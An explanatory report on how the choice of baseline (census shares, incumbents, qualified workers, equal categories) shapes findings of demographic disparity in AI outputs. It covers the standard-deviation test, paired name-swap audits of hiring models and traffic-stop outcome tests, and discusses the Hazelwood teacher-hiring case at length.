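# Choosing the baseline for judging disparities in AI outputs

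## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict

A bias evaluation of an AI system usually counts how often different groups appear in the system's outputs, or how often the system favors them, and compares the counts with an expected distribution or rate, called the baseline. Evaluators have used census shares, the make-up of an occupation, the applicants for a job, and a fifty-fifty split. These baselines often differ, so switching baselines can change the finding even when the outputs stay the same.

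In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six language models 30 times to create "a CEO in the United States", as part of a benchmark called AP-Bench. The prompt left the character's gender open. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. The paper gives four options for the baseline. Three are women's 33.0% share of current US chief executives, their 49.8% share of US residents, and the 50.0% share they would have if the two gender categories were represented equally. The fourth is to have no target.

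Even in the model with the fewest female CEOs, women's share is 44 percentage points higher than among actual chief executives and 27 points higher than among residents. Women are above expectation on all three numbers, so in this example the choice of baseline changes the size of the gap but not its direction. With another model, the direction could change too. If 40% of its CEOs were women, it would over-represent women compared with actual chief executives and under-represent them compared with residents. Without a target, the evaluator can describe the result (most of the CEOs these models invent are women) but has no grounds for calling it a success or a failure.

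More outputs would not settle which comparison applies. An invented character has no true gender, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so no single output is an error. Only the composition of many outputs can be assessed, and that composition is just an observed share. The 33.0% figure may accurately describe the country's chief executives, but that is no reason why invented ones should match it. An evaluator who adopts it as the baseline is aiming for fidelity to the present workforce, which is sensible for a simulation of the labor market but needs some defense for a short story.

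The same paper also compares stories about other US occupations with two baselines, the occupation's real workforce and the resident population. An all-female set of nurses can be much closer to the nursing workforce than to the population, while an all-female set of engineers can be much further from the engineering workforce than from the population. Against the workforce baseline, the nurses look nearly normal and the engineers look extreme, even though both sets are all women.

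### Reference, target and disparity

A reference is a measured description of some population, with no claim that outputs should match it. The shares for chief executives and for residents are both references. A target is a baseline that someone has adopted as the standard outputs should meet for a stated use. Zheng and colleagues use "comparator" for what this report calls a baseline, and others use "benchmark".

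The reference figure itself depends on the year and on how the occupation is defined. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators*, a page on a public statistics site, puts women at 29.6% of that group in 2024. The 33.0% figure is for 2025 and covers chief executives alone. Both figures may be correct, but they differ by more than three percentage points, so an evaluator who cites "the share of women among CEOs" without a source and a definition leaves the baseline unclear.

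A disparity is the gap between a group's observed share or rate and the one expected under the baseline. If the baseline is a reference, the gap shows only that two distributions differ. To claim that the outputs fall short of what they should be, the evaluator needs a baseline that serves as a target, and must justify using the population behind it as the standard for this use.

When a system chooses among real people, evaluators often compare rates instead of shares. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its candidates that the process chooses or advances. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Say a screening tool advances 60 of 200 male applicants and 30 of 150 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Women's share also falls, from 43% of the applicants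 to 33% of those who advance.

An evaluator can't compute a selection rate for the CEO prompt, because nobody applied and so there is no number of applicants to divide by. The evaluator can still compute the share of women among the characters.

### The standard-deviation test

Some gap will appear by chance in almost any finite sample. The standard-deviation test compares the gap with the spread that chance alone would produce:

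z = (observed − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of outcomes, p is the group's share under the baseline, and np is the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random fluctuations around that count for n independent draws. The result, z, is the gap measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of heads is p = 0.5, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The result is therefore z = (60 − 50) / 5 = 2 standard deviations above the expected count. A fair coin produces a gap at least this large, in either direction, in roughly one in twenty such experiments, and a gap of at least three standard deviations in about one in 370.

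Now suppose the maker had weighted the coin to land heads 60% of the time. For the same tosses, the expected count becomes 60 and z becomes zero. The baseline enters the formula as p, and the calculation runs the same way whether or not p is the right number.

The usual threshold comes from employment litigation. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about the hiring of Black teachers, the justices repeated a rule from an earlier decision of theirs: in large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes it suspect to suppose that race played no part. "Two or three" is a loose standard, and the CEO example happens to fall into the looseness. For the model with the fewest women, 77% of 30 characters is 23. Against 33.0%, the expected count is 9.9 and z is about 5.1. Against 49.8%, the expected count is 14.9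 and z is about 2.9. A reviewer who insists on three standard deviations would therefore find a disparity with the first baseline and none with the second. (Thirty is also a small sample for a rule that the Court stated for large ones.)

A larger sample does not help in choosing the baseline. If the imaginary model produced 1,000 CEOs, 40% of them women, z would be about +4.7 against women's share of chief executives and −6.2 against their share of residents. Chance explains neither gap, and the model favors women by the first baseline but men by the second.

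The test also combines the size of the gap and the size of the sample into one number, z. Six heads in ten tosses of a fair coin give a z of 0.6, and 600 heads in 1,000 tosses give a z of 6.3, though the share of heads is 60% in both cases. A reader needs the gap in percentage points as well as z, and neither number shows what caused the gap.

### Populations that can supply the baseline

Most baselines in use come from one of these groups, or from a rule that stands in for a group:

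- The general population is everyone who lives in a place, or every adult there. It can serve for a job that most people could do. The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted it for truck drivers, on the ground that many people can drive a truck or can learn to fairly readily.
- Qualified workers are the people with the training, license or experience that a job requires. For a teaching post they are certified teachers, usually those within the area from which the school could recruit.
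- Applicants are the people who actually asked for the job, the loan or the place, and whom the system judged.
- The eligible audience is everyone to whom a system could have shown a job advertisement or a recommendation. Most of these people never applied for anything.
- Incumbents are the people who hold the job now. The 33.0% figure for chief executives describes incumbents.
- Equal categories are not a population. The evaluator gives each category the same share, however many people belong to it.

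The choice between an equal-category baseline and the general population makes little difference for gender (50.0% against 49.8%) but a large one for race. The US census table that Zheng and colleagues use has eight racial and ethnic categories, so an equal-category baseline gives each of them 12.5%. In the population, non-Hispanic White residents are 57.8% and Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander residents are 0.2%. A model whose characters exactly matched either baseline would look severely skewed against the other.

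The narrower populations have also been through more stages of selection, which affects the verdict. People become incumbents through schooling, application, screening and promotion, and a barrier at any of those stages affects the final shares. Zheng and colleagues point out that occupational statistics record the combined outcome of all the stages, so fair influences cannot be separated from unfair ones. Earlier barriers also affect who becomes a qualified worker or an applicant. If engineering schools turn women away, a comparison with qualified engineers will correctly show no gap at the hiring stage, because the employer did not cause the shortage. But the same comparison would be a poor way to find out whether women have an equal chance of becoming engineers.

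### Two legal theories of discrimination

US employment law has the longest record of argument over this choice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and plaintiffs can sue under it on two theories.

In intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, an employer treats some people less favorably because of their group. Disparate impact covers a practice that looks neutral, such as a written test, but holds back one group more than another without adequate justification. It requires no proof of motive. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes the disparate-impact provisions as a ban on practices that create unjustified barriers.

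In an intentional-discrimination case, a statistical disparity is circumstantial evidence. A gap that fair hiring would very rarely produce suggests that the hiring may not have been fair. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first prove the disparity itself. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional sequence. The plaintiff shows a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that caused it. The employer may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

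A plaintiff has a prima facie case when their opening evidence is strong enough to support a finding of discrimination if the employer offers no answer. The burden then shifts to the employer, who can still win. A rejected applicant can make such a case by showing that they belong to a racial minority, that they applied and were qualified, that they were rejected, and that the post stayed open while the employer kept looking. When the government alleges a regular practice of discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that gross statistical disparities may be enough by themselves "in a proper case", so a lot of money and reputation can depend on one percentage.

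The court record is so long largely because plaintiffs benefit from a baseline that makes the gap look large, while employers benefit from one that makes it look small. Each side therefore has a reason to attack the other's choice, and a judge has to choose between them and explain the decision in writing. Employers have also had to consider the question outside court. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in place since 1978, are the federal framework for assessing whether a hiring test has an adverse impact, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

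The second theory has lost much of its federal backing in 2026. On June 9 the Justice Department issued an opinion that would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, as Knappenberger reported. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, now prioritizes disparate-treatment claims, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. By October the agency had sent the White House, for review, its proposal to withdraw the hiring-test guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes don't repeal Title VII, and the older reasoning about populations is still just as useful for choosing one.

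Most model evaluations fall outside these rules anyway, because Title VII governs employment. It can apply to an employer who uses a model to screen applicants, but inventing a chief executive for a story isn't a hiring decision.

The baseline also has a different role in employment law, where it is a prediction of what a fair process would have produced. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that Title VII does not require a workforce to mirror the general population, but it allowed the comparison as evidence because nondiscriminatory hiring would ordinarily, over time, produce a workforce that roughly resembles the community it draws on. A large and lasting gap therefore needs an explanation. Invented people don't come from a hiring process whose results could be predicted, so an evaluator who wants to call the outputs wrong has to defend the baseline as a target.

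## First step: state what the comparison must show

Each objection to a model's outputs calls for a different comparison, and not every comparison needs a target. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applicants and to write stories about working life for its website. A reviewer could object that the screening rule holds women back, that the company's recruitment as a whole does, or that the model gives the same résumé a lower score under a woman's name. The reviewer could also object that the stories misdescribe the workforce or that they represent people unfairly.

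| Claim | Comparison that could support it | Outside population needed? |
|---|---|---|
| This decision rule disadvantages a group | Selection rates among the people the rule judged, ideally people with similar qualifications | No |
| The whole pipeline disadvantages a group | The group's share of the final places against its share of the people who could have competed for them | Yes |
| A depiction is inaccurate | The group's share of the outputs against its measured share of the population depicted | Yes |
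| Representation is unfair | The group's share of the outputs against a target justified for that use | Yes, unless the target is a rule such as equal categories |
| The system treats like requests differently | A paired test, which changes only the group attribute | No |

An accurate figure can still be poor evidence for the claim it is cited to support. In *Hazelwood*, the trial court compared the share of teachers who were Black with the share of pupils who were Black, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that comparison. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by citing census shares to show that a screening rule is biased, because most residents never applied and so were never screened.

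A claim about a decision rule needs no outside population because the comparison is among the people the rule was applied to. The screening tool in the earlier example advanced 30% of men and 20% of women, a gap that can be found without census data. It is harder to show that the two groups were similarly qualified. Researchers who study lending adjust for facts such as credit score, income and savings, as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes, but the lender may have known something the researchers did not.

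A system can treat like requests alike and still put one group at a disadvantage. If women more often have gaps of over a year in their work history, a rule that rejects anyone with such a gap will advance a smaller share of women than men. Putting a woman's name on a man's résumé won't change the result, because the work history stays the same. The paired test therefore correctly finds equal treatment, even though the selection rates correctly show a disadvantage. In the legal terms introduced earlier, the paired test bears on disparate treatment and the selection rates bear on disparate impact.

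Evaluators sometimes unintentionally switch from one claim to the other. In Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a team auditing language models for hiring first computed the impact ratio, but the results were too imprecise for strong conclusions. The team then changed only the names and pronouns in the application materials. This removed other differences between applicants, but it also changed the question from how the groups fared to how names and pronouns affect a model's output.

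Neither comparison covers a whole pipeline. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten language models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, the models agreed with one another much more, and the share of applicants whom all of them excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. This higher share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of demographic groups. Someone whom one employer rejects can normally apply to another, but that doesn't help if every employer's model excludes them. An audit of a single model would miss this kind of exclusion.

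### How a paired test works

Economists ran paired tests on human employers long before anyone ran them on models. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they had answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, recount both experiments and apply the same design to 14 language models:

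1. Prepare a base document. Gao and colleagues built candidate profiles, with schools, grades and past jobs, to go with 6,006 real job postings.
2. Copy the document and change only the group cue. One copy of each profile carried a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name.
3. Submit each copy separately. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.
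4. Compare the answers within each pair. If both copies get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap, so the evaluator counts the pairs in which the answers differ.

The oldest model in the audit, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the White-named copy in 953 of them and only the Black-named copy in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

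The standard-deviation test also works on these pairs, with n = 1,396 and p = 0.5, because a split pair would be equally likely to favor either copy if the name made no difference. The expected count is 698 and the standard deviation is about 18.7, so the observed count of 953 is nearly 14 standard deviations above expectation. The four pairs from each posting are not fully independent, but the finding held when Gao and colleagues allowed for this. The paired design fixes p at one half, whereas in *Hazelwood* p had to come from a labor market, and each side could dispute which one.

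The method extends beyond résumés, for instance to paired prompts on political topics. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic released discrim-eval, a set of prompts about 70 kinds of decision, from job offers to parole. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the scenarios, with blanks for age, race and gender. They made sure "yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. Nine ages, three genders and five racial groups make 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 prompts. Another version of the test replaced the race and gender labels with names.

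Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability p that the model assigned to "yes" and converted it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They then used a regression to estimate how far each attribute moved the log-odds, which gave each group a discrimination score. A score of zero means no difference from the reference person. If the probability for the reference person is 50%, a score of +1 means the probability for the other group is 73%. The model they tested, Claude 2, favored women, non-binary people and people of color over white men, and it disfavored people over 60. The effects of race and of non-binary gender were smaller when the model had to infer these attributes from names. Adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

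### What recent hiring audits found

The usual direction of the gap has changed since GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or later. None significantly favored White names, and several favored Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

A wider audit also found advantages for women and Black candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations, with the demographic attributes stated outright. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but they selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after post-training. All three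 effects were much smaller beforehand, which is good evidence that post-training produced most of each effect.

Audits of still newer models have found no clear average gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They also calculated how large a gap they could have missed, which makes the null result more informative. They could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one an earlier study of charitable aid had reported, but could not do so in lending or triage. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs and found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin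 on scores or ranks.

These results apply to the prompts the researchers used, and more realistic prompts can change them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, that showed little bias on simple tests. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture and, in some runs, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their audit can't rule out the same effect in newer models.

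The measured disparity can also depend on whether the model judges candidates alone or side by side. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, made 22 models choose between two CVs, then swapped the names and asked again. Over about 30,700 choices in 70 professions, the models picked the female-named candidate 56.9% of the time. When the models scored CVs one at a time, the gap was negligible. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a decision, because the model has to pick one CV even if it would score both the same.

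Chen and Xiao (2026) show in *Beyond the Name* how misleading a forced choice can be. When they forbade ties in comparisons of résumés with different ethnic and cultural cues, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of their nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared. The forced choice may still matter to an employer with one interview slot to fill, but it is the wrong test for a tool that scores each applicant separately.

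Different outputs from the same model can also favor different groups. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues gave five older models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, and asked for a salary estimate (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026). Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, although many of the callback and selection tests had favored women. Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones used adjectives such as "empathetic". A finding that "the model favors women" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator states which output favored them and what the prompt asked for.

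### The baseline inside a paired test

A paired test needs no census figure, but its result still depends on the comparison the evaluator chooses. Discrim-eval measures every group against one reference person, a white man aged 60. Tamkin and colleagues chose "white" and "male" because these groups have historically been privileged. They chose 60 because it was the average age in their prompts, which was convenient for the regression.

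The choice of reference person determines which gaps the reader sees, though it doesn't change the gap between any two groups. Suppose white subjects are the reference and score 0, while Asian subjects score +0.3 and Black subjects score +0.5. Every group appears to do at least as well as the reference. If Black subjects were the reference instead, the scores would be −0.5, −0.2 and 0, and the model would appear to disfavor the other two groups. Reporting the gap for every pair of groups avoids this problem.

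Some evaluators instead compare each version with the original document, which can be misleading. Ul Haq and colleagues compared ranks this way. For one small model, Laya, adding the line "Gender: Male" at the top of a CV lowered the CV's rank by 1.26 places on average, and adding "Gender: Female" lowered it by 1.15. Compared with the original CV, the model seems to penalize both genders, but the two versions differ by only about a tenth of a place, so most of the drop came from the extra line itself rather than the gender it stated.

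Random variation between runs needs its own baseline. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the unchanged CVs seven times and built a top-five shortlist for each job from the average scores. A typical run of GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6% of the people on those shortlists, while demographic edits removed between 24.5% and 50.0% of the original top five. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 18.3% for reruns and 3.7% to 14.8% for demographic edits, so the edits changed the shortlist less than rerunning the model did. Harmless edits can have large effects too. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models that retrieve résumés can be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones.

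Researchers also have to choose the names. Ul Haq and colleagues used two names for most groups, so a model's reaction to one name could change a group's result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. A longer list reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't remove what names suggest about class, age and nationality.

A cue may also fail to convey the intended group. When Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the group behind each résumé, the models named the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. For the White versions they did so only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the Black and White versions may therefore be closer to comparing Black applicants with people of unstated race.

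In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that the type of cue used to signal a user's race affected responses more than the race it signaled. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, and signaled race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. With the same type of cue, the responses to Black and White users shifted in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.98). With different types of cue for the same group, the correlation fell to about 0.66. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favor Black users with some cues and disfavor them with others.

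Finally, both groups must receive the same base documents. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, Black names appeared on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points at baseline against 3.39 for the comparison group. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points against Black names, which shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

The documents can also misrepresent the decision. The triage profiles in that audit came from Morla and colleagues' *AgentFairBench* (2026). A clinician who reviewed them for that paper objected that a yes-or-no answer was the wrong format, because triage decides how soon to see patients and doesn't turn them away.

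### Tests developed for traffic stops

Evaluators can't always rerun a decision with a different name. Researchers who study traffic stops have records of what officers did, but they have struggled to say which population the stopped drivers should resemble. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists some of the populations that researchers have tried: residents, licensed drivers, people under arrest and reported crime suspects. Others used drivers caught by radar and cameras, or drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes, on the theory that such crashes sample the people on the road. None of these populations quite matches the drivers an unbiased officer would stop.

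In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway proposed the "veil of darkness" test, which looks for racial bias in traffic stops without estimating who was on the road. It uses stops made after dark as the baseline, because officers then have more trouble seeing a driver's race before they decide on a stop. Suppose Black drivers account for 30% of stops shortly before nightfall and 24% shortly after. If the drivers haven't changed, the difference suggests that race influenced the daytime stops.

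*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) states the test's core assumption, that drivers' risk of carrying contraband does not change abruptly around twilight. A shift in who is driving could also produce a difference without any bias. If street lighting lets officers see drivers' faces at night, the test will understate the influence of race.

Gera and Pierson (2024) come closer to a paired test with real records in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*. They studied drivers whom police stopped more than once and whose recorded race varied between stops. The same driver was more likely to be searched or arrested when officers perceived them as Hispanic rather than white.

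The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares groups by what happened after the decision. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers it accepts should repay more often than its other borrowers. If police searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of other drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The evaluator needs outcomes only for the people the lender accepted or the officers searched.

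Unfortunately, the success rate can mislead even when everyone faces the same standard. Suppose police stop 1,000 white and 1,000 Black drivers, and 900 in each group have a 1% chance of carrying contraband. The other 100 white drivers have a 75% chance and the other 100 Black drivers have a 50% chance. Officers can tell who is who, and they search anyone with a chance of at least 10%. They therefore search 100 drivers in each group and find contraband on about 75 white drivers and 50 Black drivers. An evaluator using the outcome test would conclude that officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence, but the threshold was 10% for both groups. (The probabilities are from Simoiu and colleagues' example.)

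This is the problem of inframarginality. A double standard affects the people near the threshold, but the success rate averages over everyone above it, including people any officer would search.

The same problem can hide real discrimination. Suppose that 100 white drivers have a 50% chance of carrying contraband and another 100 have a 5% chance, while 100 Black drivers have a 95% chance and another 100 have a 5% chance. Everyone else is still at 1%. Officers now search white drivers whose chance is at least 10%, but Black drivers whose chance is at least 5%. They search 100 white drivers and find contraband on about 50. They search 200 Black drivers and find it on about 100. Both success rates are 50%, so the outcome test detects no discrimination, even though officers searched 100 Black drivers with a 5% chance and let white drivers with the same chance go.

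Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate both the thresholds and the distribution of risk in each group. They applied it to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. But search rates and success rates alone can't determine the thresholds. The same paper shows this with two situations that have identical rates but in which officers discriminate against opposite groups. The threshold test therefore also assumes a particular structure for how risk varies across groups and police departments, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on that assumption.

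Evaluators can use an outcome test on an AI system that approves loans or recommends hires if someone later records repayments or job performance. They can't use the test on invented characters, because there are no real outcomes to record.

### What paired tests cannot detect

An average gap of zero can hide gaps in individual decisions. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests, including a version of discrim-eval adapted to gender and occupations, on the same ten models. That version's net score was close to zero because large effects on individual questions canceled out. An employer who uses a model for only one of those decisions would get the gap for that decision, so the evaluator should report results by type of decision as well as overall.

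A test that swaps only names may also miss the effects of other details in a document. Chen and Xiao removed names and gave every résumé the same language section, but models could still infer the applicant's background from descriptions of community work and interests, identifying the intended group about 76% of the time on average. Chen and Xiao found that these descriptions had very little effect on the models' scores, but a name swap would not have revealed any such effect.

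A paired test also cannot show which attribute a model assigns when the prompt leaves it open, because the test supplies the attribute. A model might write equally long and equally flattering stories about a female CEO and a male CEO, but still make nearly all CEOs women, or nearly all men, when the prompt says only "a CEO".

Results from choices between candidates don't predict that skew either. In Guey and colleagues' tests, models choosing between equally qualified candidates mostly favored women, but in free generation they stayed closer to occupational stereotypes. Zheng and colleagues found mostly female chief executives in free generation, which goes against the stereotype. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, so they don't establish one general direction. To measure the skew for a particular model and use, the evaluator has to leave the attribute unspecified,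 count who appears, and compare the count with an outside population or a target.

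## Choosing a labor market: who is qualified and where they live

Before comparing a system's choices with an outside population, an evaluator must decide who belongs in that population. In hiring cases, US courts usually look to the relevant labor market, which consists of people who are qualified for the job and live in the area from which the employer draws or could draw workers. Gastwirth (1981), in *Estimating the demographic mix of the available labor force*, calls comparison with this population the demographic method. The alternative, the applicant-flow method, compares the hiring rates of minority and majority applicants and may give a conflicting result.

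Both parts of the definition are open to dispute. In *Hazelwood*, the appeals courts had little trouble deciding who was qualified, but the choice of geographic area determined whether the employer's recent hiring showed a significant gap.

### The Hazelwood teachers

The Hazelwood School District covered 78 square miles in northern St. Louis County, Missouri. It hired its first Black teacher in 1969. In the 1973–74 school year, 22 of its 1,231 teachers (1.8%) were Black. The federal government sued the district in 1973, alleging a regular practice of intentional discrimination.

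The government supplemented its statistics with other evidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *United States of America v. Hazelwood School District* (1976), described a hiring process with almost no standards. The district's 23 principals chose the teachers for their own schools, with only the instruction to hire the "most competent" person. One principal testified that interviewing an applicant was "like dating a girl". The district had recruited at predominantly white universities in several states but had never seriously recruited at Missouri's two predominantly Black colleges. The government also presented evidence about 55 Black applicants whom Hazelwood had rejected.

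The trial court nevertheless ruled for the district. It noted that the number of Black teachers had kept pace with the number of Black pupils, who made up about 2% of enrollment. But pupils don't compete for teaching jobs, so their racial makeup doesn't show who could have filled the posts. Under this comparison, a district with few Black pupils could reject any number of qualified Black teachers without showing a gap.

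The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit instead compared Hazelwood's staff with all teachers in the city and county of St. Louis, 15.4% of whom were Black in the 1970 census. It also found that Hazelwood had discriminated against 16 of the 55 individual applicants, and it ordered judgment for the government.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labor market. But it set aside the court of appeals' judgment because that court had ignored the possibility that Hazelwood's recent hiring would rebut the government's case, and had accepted the 15.4% figure without considering the district's objection to it.

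### Whole staff or new hires

Title VII did not apply to public employers until March 24, 1972. Hazelwood had 1,231 teachers in 1973–74 and had hired 405 over that school year and the one before, so it had hired at least 826 of them earlier. Discrimination in those earlier decisions could have left the staff almost entirely white even if the district had hired fairly afterward. The Court therefore looked at the new hires. Ten of the 282 teachers hired in 1972–73 were Black, as were 5 of the 123 hired in 1973–74, for a total of 15 of 405, or 3.7%.

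Whether we count all staff or only new hires can change the result even if the baseline stays the same. Excluding the city, 5.7% of the county's teachers were Black. The U.S. Supreme Court calculated that, at that rate, Hazelwood's 1973–74 staff should have included about 70 Black teachers. It included 22, a shortfall of more than five standard deviations. For the new hires, the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

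An employer that started using a screening model this year would face the same problem. Most of its staff would have been hired before then, so their makeup would be poor evidence about the model's choices.

### 15.4% or 5.7%

St. Louis County surrounds the city of St. Louis but does not include it. The city's school district had been trying to maintain a teaching staff that was 50% Black. Hazelwood argued that this policy distorted the 15.4% figure and that the right comparison was with the county alone.

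The standard-deviation test shows how much depended on the answer. With n = 405 new hires, 15 of them Black:

| Baseline | Expected Black hires | One standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county, 15.4% | 62.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| County alone, 5.7% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Only the first gap is large enough to cast doubt on the hiring under the rule of two or three standard deviations. The U.S. Supreme Court also calculated the gaps for each school year separately and got the same result. Measured against 15.4%, the shortfall was more than five standard deviations in the first year and more than three in the second. Measured against 5.7%, it was less than two in the first year and less than one in the second.

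The justices declined to choose between the figures. They sent the question back to the trial court, adding that the best figure might well lie somewhere in between, and listed five things it should consider:

1. whether the city's policy was already in effect in 1970, when the census collected the figures
2. how far the policy had changed the racial make-up of the city's teaching staff from what it would otherwise have been
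3. how far the city's recruiting had drawn away teachers who might otherwise have applied to Hazelwood
4. how far Black teachers in the city would have preferred jobs in other districts such as Hazelwood
5. what the experience of other school districts in the county indicated about leaving the city out

The evidence in the record was incomplete. In 1970, 42% of the city's teachers were Black, which could mean the policy had not yet begun or the city had not yet reached its goal. The city also ran a teachers' college whose 1973 graduating class was 60% Black, and Hazelwood argued that the city's schools had an advantage in recruiting those graduates.

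A rough calculation shows how much the second consideration could matter. The census counted slightly more than 19,000 teachers in the area. If 42% of the city's teachers and 5.7% of the county's were Black, the city must have employed about 5,000 teachers for the overall share to be 15.4%. If only 30% of the city's teachers would have been Black without the policy, and the Black teachers it did not hire would have left the area, the overall share would have been about 12.2%. The number of Black teachers among Hazelwood's new hires would still be more than five standard deviations below the number expected from that share.

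The assumption about where those teachers would have gone matters a lot. If they had instead traded places with white teachers in the county, the overall share would still be 15.4%, but the county's share would rise from 5.7% to about 10%. Hazelwood raised only the possibility that the city's policy made the higher figure too high, but the policy could also have made the lower figure too low.

The county figure may also reflect discrimination by other districts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit recounted that, before 1954, districts in the county assigned Black teachers only to Black schools. If some of Hazelwood's neighbors were still avoiding Black applicants in 1970, comparing Hazelwood with them would treat their discrimination as normal.

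### The separate opinions

Justice Stevens dissented and would have ruled for the government. He included the city in the labor market because about a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired lived there when hired. Hazelwood had offered no evidence about wages, commuting or the relative appeal of city and suburban schools that might justify excluding the city. The city employed about 2,000 Black teachers, and Stevens did not believe that all of them were unavailable to Hazelwood.

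Stevens also thought the district's argument would fail even if the city were left out. With the 5.7% baseline, random selection would be expected to produce 23 Black hires, and Hazelwood had hired 15. One of his law clerks calculated that a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. Stevens considered this weak evidence of discrimination, but certainly not evidence of fair hiring. Justice Brennan, who agreed with sending the case back, likewise wrote that even if the lower figure did not help the government, Hazelwood could not use it to rebut the rest of the government's case.

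A gap of 1.7 standard deviations is consistent with fair hiring, but also with a fairly large amount of discrimination. An evaluator who reports it as "no bias found" claims more than the test can support. This mistake is easy to make when a result is small or borderline.

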